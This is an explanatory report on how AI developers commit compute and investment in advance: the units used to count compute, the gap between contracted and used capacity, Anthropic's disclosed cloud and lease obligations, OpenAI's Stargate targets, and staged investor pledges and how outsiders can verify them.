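# Advance commitments of compute and investment by AI developers, and how they are verified

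## What does it mean to commit compute or money in advance?

An advance commitment of compute is a promise to buy, fund or set aside computing power that an AI developer will later use to train, study and run AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI. The cloud companies need years to build the largest data centres and want some assurance that somebody will pay, so developers make commitments before the capacity exists. Investors also promise developers money to be paid in instalments, and some developers have promised part of their compute to a cause, usually AI safety research.

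These commitments also matter for policy. Several proposals would limit how much compute a developer may use or how much it may spend. A developer might weaken such a limit by labeling some of its compute as serving a permitted purpose, or by moving its use into another year. Whether this works, and whether anyone could detect it, depends on the unit of the commitment, when the chips arrive, and what they are used for.

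### Four ways to count compute

Researchers usually give the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. A chip-hour, another unit of compute, is one AI chip available to the developer for one hour. Engineers often describe a data centre by its electrical power, in megawatts or gigawatts. Budgets and contracts give amounts in money.

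*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calculates the number of operations by multiplying the number of chips by the peak speed of each, the running time and the utilisation. Utilisation is the fraction of its theoretical peak speed that a chip achieves in real work. Chips fall short of that peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for the result of an earlier calculation.

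Take 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second each, which is close to the figure for Nvidia's H100 chip working with 16-bit numbers. Run them for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 40% utilisation:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

Erben and colleagues put utilisation in language-model training at between 20% and 60%. The same chips can therefore perform between 1.6 × 10^26 and 4.7 × 10^26 operations in the same 90 days, depending on utilisation. The other units also depend on assumptions.

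| Unit | The same 90-day run | What the figure depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3.1 × 10^26 | Utilisation and number format |
| Chip-hours | 216 million | Type of chip |
| Electrical power | About 145 MW for the computing equipment, about 200 MW for the whole site | Chip generation, and which equipment counts |
| Money | $324–540 million | Rental price, here $1.50–2.50 per chip-hour |

A chip-hour yields more operations with each generation of chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses the example of ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020 with about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s. At 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 operations; the same number of chip-days on H100s would yield eight times as many. The number format also matters, since an H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. To compare mixed fleets, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*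 (2026) converts every chip into "H100-equivalents" based on its rated 8-bit speed.

Power has the same problem. A server draws 1,275 watts for each H100 and 1,833 watts for each newer GB200 chip, but a GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of the newer chips holds about three-quarters more compute. This effect is visible at OpenAI, which disclosed that its power capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 the year after, while Epoch AI estimates that its computing power quadrupled each year. Power figures can also cover either the chips alone or the whole site. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre full of GB200 systems draws 2.44 times as much power at its peak as the chips alone, once servers, network switches, cooling and losses are included. "One gigawatt" could therefore mean a gigawatt of chips or, if it covers the whole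 site, about 410 megawatts of them.

Money is the least precise unit of all, because the amount of compute it buys varies. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what its P100 cost in 2016, and Epoch AI puts its performance at roughly 200 times as high. Rental prices also differ between customers on the same day. *The Great GPU Shortage*, a newsletter article from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes customers competing to pay $14 an hour for one of Nvidia's B200 chips at short notice, while others renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had signed two or three years before. In August 2026, the derivatives exchange CME Group (2026) announced futures on chip rental prices, each contract covering a month's rent of one chip, with a launch planned for 5 October if regulators agreed. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which would rent 2.9 million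 H100-equivalents for a year at $2 an hour, but only 1.9 million at $3.

How two developers compare can depend on the unit used. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, but according to a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, Anthropic ended that year with about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity. Epoch AI treats the memo with some caution because it is one company's estimate of a rival. It suggests that Anthropic's growth may have come late in the year, that its chips may be cheaper or less power-efficient, or that the accounting differs. All of these could be true at once. On these figures, Anthropic would meet a limit of half of OpenAI's compute if the limit were measured in dollars, but would exceed it if the limit were measured in megawatts.

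### Chips held and operations performed

The chips that a developer holds on a given day are a stock. The operations those chips perform over a month or a year are a flow. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against mixing up total operations with speed, and give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip: its speed is 312 trillion operations a second, and a week at that speed comes to 1.9 × 10^20 operations. (The example assumes full utilisation, which no real run achieves.)

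Rules can apply to either quantity. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on training runs above 10^26 operations, a flow. It also required reports on computing clusters above a certain speed, and Heim and Koessler note that merely possessing such a cluster triggered this requirement.

The distinction matters for any scheme that moves compute between years, because operations cannot be saved for later. In *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, a Chinese news article on the planned futures, 杨 writes that computing capacity, unlike oil and gold, cannot be stored, and that the value of an idle hour is lost. A developer that leaves its chips off in June can still use them in July, but it cannot recover the operations they would have performed in June. It can keep only the results of operations it has already run, such as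 a trained model or a dataset.

### From contract to use

Compute committed in advance passes through four stages: it is contracted, delivered, allocated and used. In a hypothetical example, a developer signs a contract in 2026 for 10,000 chips starting in January 2028, which comes to 21.6 million chip-hours over the first 90 days. The supplier runs late and only 8,000 chips are working, so 17.3 million chip-hours are delivered. The developer allocates a quarter of those, or 4.3 million, to safety research. The safety team keeps its chips busy 70% of the time and so uses 3.0 million. The developer can truthfully claim that it gave safety a quarter of its compute, even though the team used 14% of the chip-hours contracted. These figures also don't show what the team ran during those hours.

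The gap between contract and delivery is large. In November 2026, the biggest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) was the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic. About 1,037 megawatts were working there, out of 1,925 planned for 2028. Stargate, the $500 billion building programme for OpenAI, should exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Its first site, at Abilene in Texas, had reached about 0.8 gigawatts in November. These figures come from satellite images, permits and company statements. They measure how much power a site could draw, but a site may run below capacity, and several users may share it.

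Allocation is harder for outsiders to see than delivery. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind's share of Google's chips at the end of 2025 was equivalent to between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100s. It attributes the wide range to not knowing how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and the rest of its business. Reported figures suggest that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and training and the other half for serving customers.

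Even a developer's total compute can be ambiguous. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines, and Amazon and Google do the same with Anthropic's. Whether those machines are counted changes the estimate of a developer's compute by 10–25%, and Epoch AI points out that the developer may be unable to switch them to research. A developer that promises "a fifth of our compute" therefore has to specify whether the total includes these machines.

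Developers decide very late how to use their chips. According to Erben and colleagues, a developer planning a large training run knows three to twelve months ahead roughly how large a model it wants and how many chips it could have. It settles the configuration and assigns the chips only in the last days or two weeks before the start, a point that the study calls the "resource commitment". A purchase contract signed years earlier cannot include these details, because nobody knows them yet.

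### Three kinds of promise, and how a limit differs

A contract to buy computing capacity, such as Anthropic's multi-year purchases from cloud companies, requires the supplier to deliver the capacity and the developer to pay for it. Many such contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the buyer owes an agreed minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. Capacity contracts generally let the buyer decide what to use the compute for.

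An investor promises money, and may pay it in stages and subject to conditions. The developer still has to buy compute with that money, at a price that neither side knows when they sign the agreement.

A developer can also pledge to reserve compute for a particular purpose. In 2023, for example, OpenAI promised to give research on controlling AI systems smarter than people 20% of the compute it had secured. The developer's own researchers or the public would benefit from such a pledge, but they may have no enforceable contract.

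All three are promises to do at least a minimum, whereas a limit on compute or spending sets a maximum, whether for a training run, a company or a country. A developer can therefore keep all its promises and still break a limit. If it obeys the limit by leaving chips idle, a take-or-pay contract still obliges it to pay for them. That gives a developer with large contracts a reason to resist a limit or look for a way around it.

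Reserving 20% of a developer's compute for safety leaves at most 80% for other work at any given time, but this is a weak limit if total compute is growing quickly. OpenAI's computing power grew fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, the remaining 80% equals the developer's entire capacity about two months earlier.

### Labels, postponements and unused allowances

An earmark is a label that reserves compute or money for a stated purpose. A developer that labels 2,000 of its 10,000 chips "safety research" in its books has earmarked them, even if they sit idle all year.

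Deferred allocation means assigning compute or money in one period and using it in a later one. For example, a developer might grant its safety team a million chip-hours in 2027 for experiments the team runs in 2028. Chip-hours cannot be stored, so the team holds a claim on the developer's 2028 chips, rather like a debt. It matters which chip the claim is measured in, because a GB200-hour is worth about two and a half H100-hours.

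Carry-over lets a developer add the unused part of one period's limit to the next period's limit. If the limit is 10^26 operations a year and the developer performs 6 × 10^25 in 2027, it can perform up to 1.4 × 10^26 in 2028 with carry-over, but only 10^26 without it.

### Recording, enforcing and verifying

A commitment is recorded when its terms are set down where others can later find them, such as in a contract, a company filing or a public statement. Enforcing it means ensuring that a breach carries a penalty. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes visibility, the ability to track AI development, from enforcement.

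A commitment can be clearly recorded, enforceable or verifiable without being all three. A take-or-pay contract is a precise record, and a supplier can sue on it, but a paid invoice doesn't show what the chips ran. A pledge on a company's website is a record, but perhaps nobody can enforce it. Satellite images can verify that a data centre exists and roughly how much power it can take, without obliging anyone to finish it. A legal cap with heavy fines achieves little if the regulator has only the developer's own figures. The UN board accepts that outsiders could verify, now or in the near future, the amount of compute and how it is divided between training and serving users, but it does not regard self-reporting as a substitute for outside oversight.

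Erben and colleagues describe a check that a regulator could do on paper. The regulator would ask for the hardware calculation above and compare it with a second estimate, which multiplies six by the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable internal values) and by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and a more detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25. Honest hardware and model estimates can differ by a factor of two, so they would treat only a gap above tenfold as evidence that a developer had broken the rules. A developer that falsified both sets of inputs consistently would pass. Erben and colleagues also concede that the hardware total cannot show what particular operations were used for. A regulator with accurate hardware records could therefore know how much compute a developer used in a year,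 but not whether the promised share went to safety research.

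## How do AI developers reserve computing capacity years ahead?

AI developers reserve compute by signing contracts with cloud companies, chip suppliers and data-centre operators. The fullest public account comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which had to describe its contracts to investors before it sold shares on the stock market in November 2026. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by 10 November the company had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Anthropic must pay for some of the capacity even if it doesn't use it, but it can leave one of the largest deals on three months' notice.

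### Why developers buy early

The more capacity a developer wants, the longer it has to wait. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how much time would pass between planning a new AI model and deploying it, at different levels of investment in compute:

| Investment in compute | What the developer has to do | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About half a year |
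| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Have a chip factory upgraded | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Have a new chip factory built | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in investment adds about one year to the lead time, so a $300 billion investment takes four or five years longer than a $30 million one. These estimates are rough. Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, should take four or five years. Epoch AI accepts that lead times might grow only half as fast as it expects. Even then, a developer that waits to order a gigawatt of chips until it needs them will probably not get them the same year.

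Developers also buy early because computing capacity is scarce. Anthropic told investors in a confidential draft of its prospectus that demand for advanced AI would probably exceed supply, and that access to computing power was becoming the main constraint on AI development, according to *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report carried by CNA in September 2026. Anthropic has had more demand than it could serve. It credits capacity bought 12 to 18 months ahead for the rise in its revenue per dollar of compute, from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

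A developer that has reserved too little capacity can rent more at short notice, but at a higher price. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term compute, about half of its $9.9 billion compute bill for the quarter, and to a $2.0 billion charge for a programme that matches employees' donations. Anthropic wrote that the short-term capacity cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, but did not say how much more.

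Reserving too much is also expensive, because Anthropic would still owe its suppliers for years if its customers cut their use or left. Many of them can do so with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

### What the contracts oblige Anthropic to pay

Google and Amazon have the simplest terms, which require the customer to spend a minimum amount or pay the shortfall. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, between May 2026 and April 2036. If it spends less, it must pay Amazon the difference and receives nothing in return. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* calls this a true-up provision. Anthropic has a strong reason to keep the chips busy, because using more capacity doesn't increase its total payments until its spending reaches the minimum.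 It can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach.

Take-or-pay terms make Anthropic pay for chips it leaves idle, but other clauses protect it from paying for chips that never arrive. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) notes that Anthropic may cancel any tranche of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. This clause could matter soon, because Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving late. Nscale, a data-centre company with a contract worth up to $44.6 billion, can bill Anthropic only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Lambda, another data-centre company, has a contract worth about $41.3 billion, and either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda fails to secure the lease on a building in time.

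Broadcom, which produces Google's TPU AI chips, supplies capacity to Anthropic through five-year equipment leases. The rent totals about $161.2 billion before interest, and neither side can cancel unless the other defaults. Other companies may carry part of the risk. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for too little, Broadcom must cover part of the loss, up to about $43 billion.

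Anthropic's contract with Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) is much less binding. It could cost up to $120.5 billion into 2029, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. From the spring of 2027, Anthropic will be committed only to paying for the notice period, which would cost about $9.3 billion at the full rate of about $3.1 billion a month.

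Anthropic's least binding contract, with SpaceXAI, is also its largest by annual cost. At full delivery it would cost about $37 billion a year, while Sean calculates that the minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft together average about $34 billion a year. SpaceXAI, which develops rival models, could also decide to leave, so a large part of Anthropic's capacity for the next few years is less secure than its total commitments suggest.

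An option would let a developer take capacity later without obliging it to do so. None of the large deals is a pure option, but two come close. AMD has agreed to supply capacity that should cost more than $20 billion if Anthropic takes the full initial amount. Anthropic has made no fixed dollar commitment, but it can cancel the agreement only if AMD breaches it. Google and other suppliers are due to provide further TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125–150 billion. Anthropic's payments will depend on how much capacity they make available and on conditions for its deployment.

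The next table compares the terms for the six largest partners in the September draft with those in later public filings. The sources are CNA for the September draft, Tom's Hardware for the 26 October filing, and Sean for the 2 November changes to Google's and Microsoft's terms.

| Supplier | September draft | Public filings | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $111.1bn | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and does not remedy it |
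| Amazon | At least $110bn | At least $110bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and does not remedy it |
| Microsoft | $31.4bn | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | The same for Microsoft, and for tranches not yet delivered |
| Broadcom | About $161.2bn | About $161.2bn | Five-year leases; first capacity in 2026, more from 2027 | Only after a default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $84.5bn | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, once the initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
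| AMD | Expected to exceed $20bn | Expected to exceed $20bn, with no fixed commitment | First capacity in 2027 | Only if AMD commits a serious breach and does not remedy it |

Several of these suppliers have also invested in Anthropic or agreed to invest, so their own money may help pay for the chips.

Epoch AI expected investors to expand compute in steps and check the returns after each one, because nobody knows how large the returns will be. Anthropic's contracts only partly follow that pattern. It can check returns before going ahead with SpaceXAI, AMD and Microsoft's later tranches, but it has promised Google, Amazon and Broadcom about $392 billion whatever the returns.

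### How buyers and suppliers record these contracts

Under US accounting rules, a commitment to buy a service such as cloud computing does not normally count as a debt before the supplier provides the service. The developer describes the commitment in the notes to its accounts, then records an expense as it receives the service. A lease, which gives the developer control of particular equipment, goes on the balance sheet as a debt once the owner makes the equipment available. Until then, it also appears only in the notes.

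This difference greatly affects Anthropic's figures. In the filing of 2 November, its table of contractual obligations came to about $320.0 billion, of which $313.8 billion was purchase commitments, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. That leaves only about $6 billion for leases, so the table must omit nearly all of Broadcom's $161.2 billion. In the same filing, Anthropic gave a broader total of $895.4 billion, which also includes contracts it signed after 30 September and, presumably, leases that had not begun. The table covers little more than a third of that total.

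The minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, grew from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later, according to Tom's Hardware.

The supplier reports the same contract in its backlog, or "remaining performance obligations", which is revenue that customers have agreed to pay but the supplier has not yet earned. Amazon reported a backlog of roughly $578 billion for AWS at the end of September 2026. Anthropic's $110 billion minimum equals about 19% of that. Anthropic also has a backlog, from businesses that use Claude, which Kahn puts at about $10.8 billion in June. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments at the time were about 25 times as large.

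Adding up the suppliers' backlogs would not show how much capacity developers have on order. If Microsoft serves Anthropic with chips that it rents from another company, the same chips count toward both companies' backlogs. The total would also understate contracts that a customer can easily cancel, because a supplier generally counts only the period for which the customer is bound. From the spring of 2027, for example, SpaceXAI's contract might add only about three months of payments to the backlog.

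A supplier's filings can disclose a contract that the buyer hasn't published. SpaceX, the parent company of SpaceXAI, disclosed the Anthropic contract in its prospectus in May 2026, five months before Anthropic's prospectus appeared. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* gives the terms at that time as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a 90-day exit for either side. Those payments would total about $45 billion. By October the maximum had risen to $120.5 billion.

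### Why the published totals differ

Between late September and mid-November 2026, news reports gave totals for Anthropic's commitments that ranged from $417 billion to $900.9 billion. Much of the difference comes from what each total includes, although Anthropic also signed new contracts in those weeks.

| Total | Basis | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518bn | Confidential draft, reported 29 September | Six partners, with firm, cancellable and estimated amounts together |
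| $417bn | October prospectus, as UA.News relays it | Agreements that begin in 2026–2027 and last 1 to 20 years |
| $542–567bn | The same | The $417bn plus $125–150bn of capacity for 2028–2031 |
| $782–807bn | Tom's Hardware's own sum from the filing of 26 October | All the deals with named suppliers: minimums, maximums and estimates |
| $895.4bn | Filing of 2 November | All signed purchase commitments and leases, without deals that lack a fixed dollar amount |
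| $900.9bn | Filing of 10 November | The same, updated |

The September figure is the sum of six amounts in the draft: $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $84.5 billion for xAI and $20 billion for AMD, for a total of $518.2 billion. Anthropic described about 80% of the total as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The first four amounts come to $413.7 billion, almost exactly 80%. The other two are for the xAI contract, which Anthropic could largely cancel, and the AMD agreement, which has no fixed price.

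UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, which relays a Fortune article, dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025. That date can hardly be right, since Anthropic's purchase minimums at the end of 2025 were only about $55 billion, and it signed its deals with Google and Amazon in March and April 2026. The figure probably includes agreements that Anthropic signed after 2025.

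Kahn's article gives another total for Anthropic's cloud purchases, at least $475 billion. The amounts for Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda add up to about $475.8 billion, but those for SpaceXAI and Nscale are maximums. Anthropic could therefore spend far less than $475 billion without breaking any of these contracts.

The totals of about $800 billion mix firm and uncertain amounts even more. MarketWatch estimated a total of up to $807 billion, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against treating that figure as fixed liabilities. Tom's Hardware reached the same upper figure by adding up the named deals. Its sum falls to about $637 billion without the TPU capacity for 2028–2031 and the AMD agreement, neither of which has a fixed price.

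Anthropic's own total also leaves out those deals, yet it came to $895.4 billion a week later, when Google's minimum had risen by only $6.8 billion. About $250 billion must therefore come from contracts that are not on the Tom's Hardware list. Tom's Hardware acknowledges that the filing mentions deals it does not describe. Some of the money may be for Anthropic Direct, a plan under which other companies provide land, power and data-centre operations while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. UA.News puts the payments on a five-year lease for this plan at $125.2 billion, though some of that could overlap with the Broadcom leases.

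Journalists had to add up the amounts for individual suppliers because Anthropic had left its own total blank. The table of contractual obligations was empty in the first confidential draft, in five confidential amendments and in the public filing of 26 October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic filled in the table on 2 November, in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), giving a total of $900.9 billion. It also estimated that arrangements without a fixed dollar amount could cost another $150–175 billion. If they do, and Anthropic pays the $900.9 billion in full, it will spend more than $1 trillion.

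Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the $900.9 billion, about half, before the end of 2030. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, which leaves an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to December 2030. The remaining $449 billion is spread over the 15 years to 2045, an average of about $30 billion a year. Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, easily enough for the first year. Its current revenue, about $68 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, would not cover the average payments from then until the end of 2030.

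The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator that receives these filings, declared the registration effective on 18 November, the day Anthropic (2026) priced its shares. That does not mean the SEC had checked the contracts. The first page of the October filing carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged whether the prospectus is accurate.

### OpenAI's contracts and targets

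OpenAI has not published a comparable record. It filed for a share sale confidentially, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, has said the sale will not happen in 2026. Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on announcements by OpenAI and its partners, and on suppliers' reports of their own backlogs.

The best-known announcement is Stargate, a building programme with a planned cost of $500 billion. OpenAI expects to share the programme with the cloud company Oracle and the investors SoftBank and MGX, and the total does not show how much OpenAI itself must pay, or to whom. Anthropic's $518 billion, which Reuters called comparable in scale to Stargate, is instead one company's expected spending under signed agreements.

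A building target also lacks the clauses that make Anthropic's contracts binding. If Anthropic spends $30 billion less with Amazon than it committed to, it owes Amazon the $30 billion. The Stargate announcement alone does not oblige the partners to pay anyone if they build $400 billion of data centres instead of $500 billion. They would owe only what they had promised in contracts for particular sites, chips or cloud services. The partners can enlarge, shrink or delay the programme, and the amount they are contractually bound to spend may change while the headline cost stays the same. Satellite images can show how much they have built, but not whether OpenAI has a binding contract for the rest.

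Annual budgets are a third kind of figure. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic recorded compute and infrastructure costs of $18.8 billion for the first nine months, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, for capacity that suppliers had already provided. Neither figure is comparable to Stargate's $500 billion or Anthropic's $900.9 billion, which cover many years.

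### What the contracts do not show

Anthropic's filing gives its commitments in dollars. Tom's Hardware found no figures in gigawatts and no breakdown by type of chip, although Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and chips from Nvidia and AMD. An outsider would have to guess the prices to estimate how many operations Anthropic could perform in 2028.

The filing contains more about how Anthropic used its compute in the past. In the first half of 2026, compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.95 billion across all its work. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of that. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most $0.64 billion, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use:

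| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33bn | $8.95bn |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02bn | $2.38bn |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12bn | $0.64bn |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20bn | $5.93bn |

Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the same six months. That figure cannot be the compute cost of research alone, because it exceeds the $8.95 billion the company reported spending on compute for all uses.

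The share of Anthropic's compute that served paying customers fell from 44% to 27% in a year. Anthropic could shift compute towards research because it runs its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and assigns them to whatever it considers most productive. It does not disclose how it decides the split. Its contracts with suppliers fix its payments until 2033 or 2036, but it can change the split between research and customers within months.

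The accounting categories also classify compute by its purpose, which may not match the kind of calculation the chips perform. The chips do the same kind of calculation whether a customer or an Anthropic engineer asks Claude to write a program, but the compute counts as a cost of serving customers in the first case and as research and development in the second. The $5.93 billion therefore covers both the training of new models and everyday internal use, along with any safety experiments on the same chips.

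## How is investment in AI developers promised and released?

AI developers raise part of the money for their computing contracts from investors, who often announce much larger sums than they have agreed to pay. In September 2025, for example, the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. By February 2026 the two companies were negotiating a $30 billion investment instead. Nvidia could change the plan without breaching a contract because it had never signed one.

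### From announcement to cash

An announced maximum, usually worded as "up to", is the most an investor might pay and sets no minimum. A letter of intent records a deal that two parties hope to conclude and generally leaves both free to withdraw. A signed commitment obliges the investor to pay, though often only after the developer meets certain conditions. Cash received is the money the developer can spend.

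Suppose an investor announces up to $10 billion and then signs a contract for $6 billion, with $2 billion due at once and $4 billion due when a new data centre opens. All of these figures are accurate, but the developer can spend only $2 billion of the money until the centre opens. If construction finishes a year late, the other $4 billion also arrives a year late.

Public statements often combine money already invested with money only promised. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in August 2026 that the company had "invested or committed" nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Brushes Off ‘Circular Financing’ Fears After Massive Sales Beat*. Fortune (2026) described the whole sum as investments. Neither version shows how much cash the developers had received.

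Under its letter of intent with OpenAI, Nvidia would invest progressively as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt of Nvidia's systems (OpenAI, 2025). Kumar's *Why Nvidia scrapped its $100 bn OpenAI deal for a $30bn investment* reports that the plan was for ten instalments of $10 billion. Paying in stages protects the investor from paying for data centres that nobody builds. But an instalment that arrives when a gigawatt is already running comes too late to pay for its construction, so somebody else has to finance the work. Outlook Business' *Nvidia may invest up to $100 billion to build OpenAI data-centre* reports that Nvidia would have paid the first $10 billion upfront, which would have eased this problem.

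An investor can also withhold money until the developer itself changes. OpenAI's corporate structure reportedly capped Microsoft's share of its profits at $92 billion, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission. An investor who disliked such a cap might promise a second instalment only if the developer restructured to remove it. Another might pay only once the developer had listed on a stock market, where the investor could later sell its shares. Regulators or stock-market buyers could then delay the money, but the developer would still have to pay for compute on the dates in its contracts.

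### When the investor also sells the compute

Cloud companies and chipmakers often invest in developers that buy from them. The FTC staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using confidential documents that the companies had to provide. They found that the developers had to spend a large part of the money on the investor's own cloud services, an arrangement the staff called "circular spending". They also compiled these amounts from press reports and company announcements:

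| Partnership | Investment | Developer's commitment to spend on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75bn | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8bn | At least $4bn, before any commitment linked to Amazon's latest $4bn |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55bn | At least $3bn |

Anthropic promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested. Google would therefore get its money back as revenue and keep its shares, although it would have to pay to provide the service. The figure for Microsoft may include money it had not yet paid, since Microsoft described $13 billion of it as "total funding commitments" in a company filing.

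An investor can provide cloud credits instead of cash. These are a prepaid balance that the developer can spend only on the investor's cloud services. Much of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI involved credits for Azure, its cloud business, according to 3DTested's *The FTC is concerned about Big Tech-AI startup partnerships*. Credits are a better sign of future compute than the same amount of cash because the developer can't spend them on salaries or on a rival's chips. How much compute the credits buy still depends on the price the investor charges. FTC staff found that some partners received much larger discounts than certain publicly advertised ones.

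Confidential documents suggested to the FTC staff that several companies saw investments and cloud contracts as linked, although at least one of the cloud companies had claimed publicly that the two were separate and that different teams negotiated them. One company listed the opportunity for a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership. A cloud company expected to lose little if its partner ran out of money, because it could resell the computing infrastructure or use it internally.

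The staff raised the possibility that developers accept longer spending commitments than they otherwise would because the investment comes in the same package, but did not establish that this had happened. The companies' evidence ended in September 2024, and the staff did not judge whether anyone had broken the law. FTC commissioner Ferguson called the study quick and "notably narrow in scope", and argued that this limited what anyone could conclude from it.

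### Anthropic's deals with Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD

In November 2025, Anthropic announced an arrangement with two suppliers, Nvidia and Microsoft. According to the Croatian news site tportal, Nvidia might invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic would buy at least $30 billion of Azure capacity. Anthropic would also use a gigawatt of computing capacity based on Nvidia's systems.

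Some of the money could return to the companies that invested it. Nvidia would pay Anthropic for shares, Anthropic would pay Microsoft for capacity, and Microsoft would pay Nvidia for chips. Microsoft's $5 billion could return to it directly as cloud revenue. But even if both investors paid the maximum, $15 billion in total, and Anthropic spent all of it on Azure, that would cover only half of the $30 billion purchase. Anthropic would have to get the rest from its customers or other investors. Microsoft would also pay Anthropic, because it planned to offer Claude in its own products. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that the companies would increasingly be each other's customers.

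The purchase has since become a firm obligation of at least $44.9 billion, about three times what the two investors might pay. It is harder to establish how much they have paid. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, said in March 2026 that the $10 billion investment in Anthropic was probably the last of its size, according to Money.bg's *Nvidia имаше ангажимент за $100 милиарда към OpenAI. Ето как се измъкна*. Nvidia also listed the investment among its achievements when it published its annual results, but gave no amount. Neither statement confirms that Nvidia had paid the full $10 billion.

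AMD, another chipmaker, made a similar agreement with Anthropic in 2026. Besides supplying capacity, it committed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock, CNA reports. This investment would cover at most a quarter of the cost of the initial capacity, which is expected to exceed $20 billion if Anthropic takes all of it.

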